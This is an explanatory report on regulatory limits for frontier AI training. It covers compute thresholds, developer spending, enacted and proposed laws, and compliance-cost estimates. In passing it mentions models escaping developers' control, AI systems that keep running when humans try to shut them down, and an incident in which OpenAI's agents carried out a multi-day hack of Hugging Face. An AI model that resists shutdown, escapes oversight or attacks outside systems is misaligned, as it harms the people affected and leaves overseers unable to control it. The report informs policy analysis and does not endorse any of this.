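# Regulatory limits on frontier AI training: compliance costs, delay and their expected effect on large models

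## What does it take to build a frontier model, and where can a rule add cost?

Frontier models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and are usually among those trained with the most computing power. Regulatory limits on frontier AI training require developers to take steps they might otherwise skip, such as publishing a safety plan, opening their work to an outside auditor or waiting before putting a new model to use. The strictest proposals would require them to stop training. Governments have enacted some of these rules, and lawmakers and AI companies have proposed others. Supporters worry that frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or could slip out of their developers' control. Critics worry that the rules will be expensive and will slow a useful technology. Judging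 the critics' concerns requires knowing how developers build these models and what they spend.

### Compute and FLOP

The main ingredient of a frontier model is compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. To train a model, developers run huge amounts of data through it and keep adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. This process consists of simple arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers. Each step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP.

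GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2×10^21 FLOP to train, and GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2×10^25, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Training compute therefore grew ten-thousandfold in four years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known training run, at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, manages at most about 10^15 operations a second, so one H100 would need some 16,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand of them would need about two months, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

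Several laws set thresholds based on training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But a fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as data centers grow. The largest known data center, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At its theoretical top speed, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in under a day.

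### From first experiments to release

Development begins with researchers training many small models to compare designs, data and training methods before a large run. Regulators have little control over this stage because there are many runs and most fall below any threshold. They could monitor it indirectly through the data centers. Belfield describes usage reports that would go to auditors without revealing what the chips were computing, and random electronic challenges that would expose a chip being used for an undeclared run.

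Next comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous dataset. Belfield estimated in 2024 that training the most capable systems took months and used a large fraction of a company's compute. A rule requiring notice or permission fits naturally at this stage. Belfield proposes that companies first tell the government about a planned run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a "safety case", the structured argument for acceptable safety that nuclear plant operators already have to make. Eventually a regulator might approve or refuse the run, as happens with rocket launches. Belfield expects sharing a risk assessment to add little burden, because companies plan such runs carefully anyway. That seems right for notice and assessment, but an approval requirement would make the developer's schedule depend on how fast the regulator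 answers.

A government can also require better security at this stage to prevent theft of the weights. Security concerns can delay a training run even without a law. Anthropic has disclosed that it delayed training a powerful new model because of them, as The Indian Express (2026) reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more common. Much of a current model's skill at reasoning and at long, independent tasks comes from this stage. It is awkward to regulate because it has no obvious start or finish. A developer can put the same pretrained model through another round and release the result as a new product, so a rule that applied only to pretraining would not cover part of what makes models more capable. Repeated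 testing during training would capture more of it but interrupt the work more often.

Developers and outside evaluators then test for dangerous abilities and for behavior that safeguards fail to stop, though they do some of this testing throughout. A rule can specify what the tests cover, who runs them and what the developer has to publish. Testing takes staff and time, and it takes chips because the testers have to run the model, often many thousands of times.

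Most companies let their own staff use a new model before the public gets it. This internal use matters more now that models write code and run experiments, because a new model can speed up work on its successor. In a November 2026 share-offering document, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A rule can impose a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one.

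At release, the last checkpoint, Belfield imagines regulators who could authorize a high-risk model or send it back for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. A refusal is most costly at this stage because the developer has already paid for the model and has earned nothing from it.

### What a developer spends

Until recently, outsiders had to guess what it cost to build a frontier model. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. The table shows the main figures, in billions of dollars, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The last two rows are the outlet's estimates, since Anthropic does not publish its split between training, research and serving users.

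| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. About two thirds of the total went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and this is the share that rules on training and internal use would affect. Total research and development expense, which also covers staff, was $9.74 billion for the half-year. R&D World, a trade magazine, found that this was higher than the ongoing research spending of Merck, Eli Lilly, Pfizer and four other large drug companies.

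Spending has since risen again. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending for all of 2023 at $433 million, and the growth of its compute spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

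Anthropic has already signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September 2026, as CNN Chile reported in *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. A few deals are looser, including its very large contract with SpaceXAI, which it can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

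Anthropic is one fast-growing company. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for the cost of individual models across the industry. It counted hardware, energy and staff, including only the share of the chips' value that each run used up. It found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Chips and staff were the largest items. The summary page for that work, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, projected that the largest models would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

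Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. This fits its other trends. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a little over three. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database, includes a chart in which the most expensive known run as of July 2026 cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. That is closer to a doubling each year, and it leaves the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of the gap may come from secrecy, since the chart includes only models with a cost estimate. A range of 2 to 3.5 times a year is safer than any single number.

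The most expensive known training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while Anthropic's accounts show that it spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in six months. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single run is a small part of the total. Most of the money probably goes on experiments, repeated rounds of reinforcement learning and staff use of the models, which a rule about single large runs would barely affect.

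### Direct cost, delay and diverted compute

A rule can cost a developer money in three ways, and arguments about AI regulation often go wrong by mixing them up.

Direct compliance cost is the money a developer spends on the staff, tests, audits, documents and security that a rule requires. It includes, for example, the fee for a yearly visit from an independent auditor and the salaries of the people who prepare for the visit.

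Delay cost is what the developer loses because it trains, uses or releases a model later than it would have. Suppose a finished model waits six weeks for clearance. Some customers keep paying for the old model, and some move to a rival. The developer still has to make the minimum payments on its chip contracts.

Diverted compute is compute that a rule moves from capability research, which makes models more able, to safety work or to customers. If a law requires a month of testing on chips that researchers had booked for experiments, the developer loses the experiments but may receive no extra bill, because it would have rented those chips anyway. A rule that moved 5% of Anthropic's training, research and internal compute to safety work would have shifted about $300 million worth in the first half of 2026.

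Whether a developer loses money when a rule frees chips from research depends on how it uses them. Anthropic reports that it has consistently had more customer demand than compute to meet it, so it could use those chips to serve customers. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar of compute. That is an average over all its compute, and the next dollar might bring in more or less. Still, a rule that limited capability research could raise a developer's income for a while. The loss would come later, if rivals not subject to the rule built better models in the meantime.

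The categories can overlap. A developer diverts compute if it reassigns its own chips to a required test, but incurs a direct cost if it rents extra chips instead. That cost is probably high. Anthropic said the $5 billion of short-term compute that contributed to its third-quarter operating loss cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Counting the same test in both categories would overstate the rule's burden.

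### Why size matters

Economists separate fixed costs, which stay the same however large a project is, from variable costs, which grow with it. Writing a safety plan costs about the same for a $100 million model as for a $1 billion model. A rule that reserved a set percentage of compute for safety work would cost ten times as much for the $1 billion model.

If a rule has a fixed cost *F* and a variable cost equal to a share *v* of the project's cost *C*, the burden as a fraction of the project's cost is *F/C + v*. With an illustrative fixed cost of $10 million and a variable cost of 2%, the burden is 12% for a $100 million project, 3% for a $1 billion project and 2.1% for a $10 billion project. The burden falls toward 2% because the fixed cost becomes a smaller share of a larger project.

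As training costs grow, a fixed compliance cost becomes a smaller share of the total. A compliance cost of $10 million is 10% of a $100 million run today. If the cost of a leading run grows 2.4-fold each year, the same $10 million will be about 0.7% of that cost in three years. This is one reason estimates of compliance cost as a share of training cost go out of date so fast. It also supports Belfield's view that compliance would be a small fraction of development cost, since a compute threshold selects developers with large budgets.

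Belfield's case also depended on companies doing frontier runs only once or twice a year. Anthropic released two improved models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, in September 2026 alone. Neither necessarily involved a new pretraining run, but a duty that applies to every release would have applied twice that month. The fixed-cost argument also barely applies to delay and diverted compute, because those costs grow with the company. A month's wait costs more for a developer with more customers and more chips under contract.

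## Which rules limit or slow frontier training, and which are only proposed?

No law aimed at frontier developers in the European Union or the United States caps the size of a training run or requires a license to start one. Enacted laws require developers to publish safety plans, notify regulators and report accidents, and Illinois will add yearly outside audits in 2028. Measures that would directly delay training, such as a waiting period or an emergency order to stop, exist only in bills and proposals.

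### Publishing and notifying

The lightest rules require developers to disclose what they are doing. Of these, the EU's AI Act, which covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, applies most directly to training. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Companies plan large runs and reserve chips well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer can keep training without waiting for a reply.

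The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion.

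A withdrawal order would keep a model out of Europe but would not stop its developer from training the next one. Article 2 of the EU AI Act also exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only in-house.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. GPT-4 would be above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Any developer above California's threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state within 15 days about any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety plan (a "frontier AI framework") and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal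 use of models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for a repeat violation. In either state, a developer can publish its report on a model the same day it releases the model.

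A published plan can still slow training indirectly. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own plan, so a written promise to hold back a model until it passes certain tests becomes enforceable. But the developer writes the plan and can change it later if it publishes the new version with a reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own safety policy. He reads this as one document for the law and another "for real". This is one company's choice, but any developer has a reason to keep the enforceable document vague.

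### Outside audits

A published plan is harder to ignore when somebody outside the company checks it. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028.

The most detailed audit proposal is in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it.

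The base tier covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by shifting most of its work to after pretraining. These companies would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The tier has no revenue floor. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier draft would have let a lab with plenty of capital and no revenue train frontier models without any obligations.

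A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, and report to the government about every three months on the risks of its internal use of models.

The top tier, for "very large" developers, begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending over the same period. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in it. Anthropic would almost certainly be one, since it spent nearly $10 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Companies in this tier would have to hire an independent verification organization, an auditor licensed by the Department of Commerce.

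The yearly auditor would check whether a developer followed its own plan, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the plan is good enough. Under the bill, a plan is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without human oversight, or the model's escape from control. The verifier would have a lot of room for judgment, because there is no agreed way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster.

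The verifier would report at least every six months and would examine internal use as well as release. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that explanation. Development could continue throughout. Neither auditor could block a model, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

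Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, most of these requirements would not apply right away. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework and get their first audit. The government would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the duty to have a verifier would begin a year after the first one with room for clients got its license. If the government took the full 180 days, no developer would need a verifier until about 18 months after enactment.

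Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million.

### Clearance and orders to stop

President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a SAFE AI Act under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead the testing and verification of models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

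One clause of the FRONTIER Act would, in practice, create a register of large developers. It resembles a license to train because a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current filing and a paid fee, under penalty of $10,000 a day. But the filing covers only the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting one.

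The emergency powers are much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip the notice. The order lasts at most 45 days, during which the developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify it.
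2. The Secretary makes a formal written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

Together the two orders could stop a model for up to 135 days before any renewal. A developer could not go to court until the final order, except on constitutional claims. Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. Since developers often use one model to generate training data for the next, an order against one model could also delay its successor.

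Under the bill, breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $108 million a day, so a developer could in principle treat the fine as a modest added cost. The bill's other sanctions would be harder to absorb, because a court could order compliance and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

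The federal government has already halted frontier models without any such law. Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 because of export-control restrictions, and restored it on July 1 after officials lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The FRONTIER Act would create emergency orders for stopping models and make them the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An export restriction based on other grounds would probably still be lawful.

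In October 2026, news came out that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes duties much like those in the FRONTIER Act's lower tiers, plus regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. The harm threshold is similar, at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The main difference is that, under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. A developer could presumably keep working until the judge ruled, whereas a FRONTIER Act order would bind it as soon as it arrived.

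The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June as part of *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework would apply above 10^25 FLOP to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, and would tie penalties to worldwide revenue. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) stresses that the bill was an early, private draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that other safety advocates were angrier, arguing that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

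Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act. Crowell & Moring reports that it would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The bill would not restrict training before such an incident.

### Waiting periods

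No enacted law makes a developer wait between finishing a model and using it. The idea has its most prominent backer in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation. Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese outlet, gives a detailed account of them:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a model's risks before releasing it, and also when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
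- **Testing and auditing.** The government, or outside bodies that it approves, would test models and audit developers. Officials could block release, training or internal use if the risk to society were unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait.
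- **Pacing by capability.** A model that reached a certain level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards. Officials could halt training or deployment if it did not.

The fourth principle targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human involvement. It would delay a developer's internal use of a new model but would not by itself delay the release. The developer could sell the new model during the wait while its researchers kept using the old one, so the company would lose the extra speed the new model would have given them. The burden would depend heavily on what counts as "much more capable". If only rare leaps qualified, a developer might face one wait a year. If each of the improved models that companies now release every few weeks qualified, the waits could overlap and become almost continuous.

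Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work if it judges internal use to be safe. It has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and may postpone it again. Smaller research runs continue. Both steps are voluntary, and Anthropic can drop them at any time.

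Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Critics think the waiting period he proposes is too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said the proposals would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Bullock objected that the one federal bill Anthropic had promoted contained none of the sensible measures in the essay. The bill's October draft had no waiting period and would have overridden some state laws, while Amodei now wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed.

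### Caps and bans

None of these proposals sets a maximum number of FLOP for a training run. The closest to a cap is Amodei's fifth principle, which would let a model grow more capable only as fast as its developer could meet the matching safety standards. A developer could therefore raise its limit by spending more on safety work. A fixed compute limit would not allow this, but officials could check it more easily.

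Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers in the November 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring. These measures limit compute more crudely, without regulating models, because a company that cannot build in one place has to find power and land elsewhere.

The strictest federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Of the introduced bills discussed here, it is the only one that would stop training across the industry without first finding a particular model dangerous.

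How much the ban would stop depends on how it defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Some current models already meet part of this definition, and Anthropic's warning to investors was about this kind of research speed-up. The ban could cover models that companies use today if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it might cover none for a while if a model had to meet all of them.

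Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards existed. Employees who deployed unauthorized systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

### What is in force and what could follow

The table sets out the main rules as of early December 2026. A dash marks a figure that no public summary supplies.

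| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Stage affected | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Notice during training; other duties mainly from release | 3% of world turnover or €15M, whichever is higher | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500M revenue | Publish safety plan and model reports | Release; some reporting on internal use | $1M per violation | In force since January 2026 |
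| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500M revenue | Publish safety plan; report incidents in 72 hours | Mainly release | $1M, then $3M for repeats | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Yearly outside audit | Company-wide safety practice | — | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP; higher tiers by revenue and spending | Reports, audits, licensed verifier; emergency orders | Training, internal use and release | $1M a day; $10M a day and prison for breaking an order | Introduced July 2026; under revision |
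| Anthropic's draft bill | 10^25 FLOP plus $500M AI revenue or $1B research spending, in its June framework | Tests, reports, outside evaluation; court can halt a model | Mainly release and internal use | Share of world revenue, in its June framework | Private draft; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | — | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Systems in operation | — | Planned |
| Amodei's five principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Assessments, audits, 60 to 90 day wait | Training, internal use and release | — | Outline |
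| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Defined by capability | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development | Training and release | — | Introduced September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed text, but Rep. Lori Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The July text would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what that clause targets. Under Trahan's November outline, stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the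 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text of the new version by late November.

As of December 2, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Any bill this Congress does not pass before it ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but most Senate bills need 60 votes. Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces", could also veto whatever passes. Bipartisan legislation may be possible, since the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

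## How much does the direct work of compliance cost?

Direct compliance probably costs the largest developers less than 1% of what they spend on research and development. The much larger figures in circulation, including a widely repeated 17%, are for small AI products.

### The Future Society's estimate from 2023

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* gave the first detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, published it in December 2023, when EU negotiators were still arguing over whether the AI Act should bind the makers of general-purpose models. The nonprofit used the estimate to argue for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. The numbers are dated and come from an interested party, but they are easy to check because The Future Society listed its assumptions.

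It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a clause in the European Parliament's draft that it rated as the heaviest set of duties proposed. The table shows its estimates for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and for one trained with 10^26 FLOP, more than any company was known to have used.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
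| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | about €0.8 million | about €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1.99 billion |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation would require five extra staff. Three would be operations and legal staff paid €200,000 a year each, and two would be researchers paid €424,906 each, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. Three months of their time would cost about €362,500. It also assumed that each tenfold increase in compute makes the work a third longer, so evaluating a 10^26 model would take about five and a third months.

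The Future Society assumed that outside experts conducting an external evaluation charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month. It also assumed that the developer assigns one and a half of its own staff to help them and that the evaluator charges another €30,000 for support. It assumed three months of evaluation for a 10^26 FLOP model, which would cost about €216,000. It expected 90% of models that size to fail the first evaluation and need a second, so it multiplied the cost by 1.9.

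Documentation costs a flat €360,000 at any size. Nearly all of that is for a quality management system, which the European Commission put at about €330,000 in 2021. The system is the set of written procedures a company uses to check its own work.

Between the two columns, compute rises a hundredfold and the investment about 33-fold, but the compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold. It would have to be 14 times larger, about €20 million, to reach 1% of the investment in a 10^26 model. Doubling the salaries or the size of the team would therefore still leave it well below 1%.

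The choice of denominator affects the compliance share more. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, reasoning that a developer must secure them before training. But the same chips later train and run other models. If one run used up a tenth of the hardware's value, the compliance share for the 10^26 model would be about 0.6%.

### What the estimate left out

The Future Society leaned toward high costs in some places. It used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times European ones, and included the cost of repeat evaluations. The bigger weakness is that its estimate omits the cost of cybersecurity, although Article 28b also required suitable cybersecurity throughout a model's life. The estimate also omits the cost of delay. Its 10^26 model spends more than five months in internal evaluation, and the estimate counts the evaluators' wages for those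 months but not lost sales.

It also leaves out the compute that testers use, which can cost more than the testers themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. To investigate, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their work used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, six days of work by three experts would cost $54,000, about a seventh as much.

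OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and their list price of $400,000 overstates what it paid to run the chips. Anthropic took in almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's margins are similar, the credits cost it perhaps $60,000. The list price is the better measure when chips are scarce, because OpenAI could have sold that capacity to customers.

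In a second incident, thieves stole METR's credentials and ran up a $600,000 bill over three weeks. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, METR did not notice because its evaluations routinely consume large volumes of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. Because an extra $200,000 a week did not stand out, METR's normal usage is probably large too.

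### Redoing the sum for 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for rigorous outside audits that would draw on companies' confidential information, estimates that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. Continuous access would cost several million dollars a year, which is the closest available price for the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company. The lowest of these prices would not have covered METR's token bill, so an audit's cost depends on whether the developer donates the compute. Free credits make audits cheaper but leave the auditor dependent on the company it is checking.

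A shortage of auditors could raise prices. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, warned that Europe had far too few qualified certification bodies, which might make early prices much higher. Demand for testing will also grow, since analysts expect about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Each audit covers a whole company, so the number of audits will grow more slowly than the number of models, but each auditor will have more models to examine.

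The cost of protecting model weights is the hardest to estimate. Nobody seems to have published what it costs to defend a frontier model against a well-funded thief, and part of the spending is not a compliance cost, since developers already want to keep their weights from rivals.

The table gives two illustrative cases for a large developer's yearly compliance costs. The audit figures use the prices above, and the testing compute is a multiple of METR's $400,000. The staff numbers are assumptions, and each person costs $500,000 a year including overhead.

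| Item | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | $10M (20 people) | $50M (100 people) |
| Compute for testing | $2M (5 METR-sized projects) | $20M (50 projects) |
| Outside audits | $0.3M (one limited audit) | $3M (three deeper audits) |
| Embedded evaluators | None | $5M |
| Documents and reporting | $0.4M | $4M |
| Protection of weights | $10M (20 people) | $100M (200 people) |
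| Total | about $23M | $182M |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on research and development at a rate of about $19.5 billion a year. Direct compliance work would cost 0.12% of that in the lower case and 0.93% in the higher case. Security, the item with the weakest evidence, makes up more than half of the higher case, which falls to 0.4% without it.

The share is larger for a smaller company. A developer that only just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have spent $10 billion on AI development over three years, or $3.3 billion a year. Compliance would cost 0.7% of that in the lower case and 5.5% in the higher case, though such a company would probably have fewer models to test and could manage with a smaller staff.

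Dividing a company's yearly compliance bill by the cost of a single training run overstates the burden. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projected training costs of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. The higher compliance estimate is 18% of the cost of a $1 billion run, but it covers a year's work on all of the company's models.

According to Mondaq, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which will require yearly audits. This is weak evidence that the companies can manage the cost, since OpenAI would have had less reason to endorse the law if it expected audits to be a serious expense. But a large company may also welcome a cost that is harder for smaller rivals to bear.

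### Where the 17% and the €400,000 come from

Arguments about AI rules often include two larger figures, a 17% increase in the cost of an AI project under the EU AI Act and a compliance cost of up to €400,000. Both go back to the study by Renda and colleagues, who estimated the cost of the European Commission's first draft of the Act in 2021. Neither figure covers Article 28b, which Parliament did not propose until 2023.

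They began with an "AI unit", a single AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. For each of five requirements, they listed the tasks it would create and took the hours from standard tables that the German government's statistical office uses. They then added new staff and purchases of outside data and services:

- Training data: €2,763
- Documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- Information for users: €3,627
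- Human oversight: €7,764
- Robustness and accuracy: €10,733

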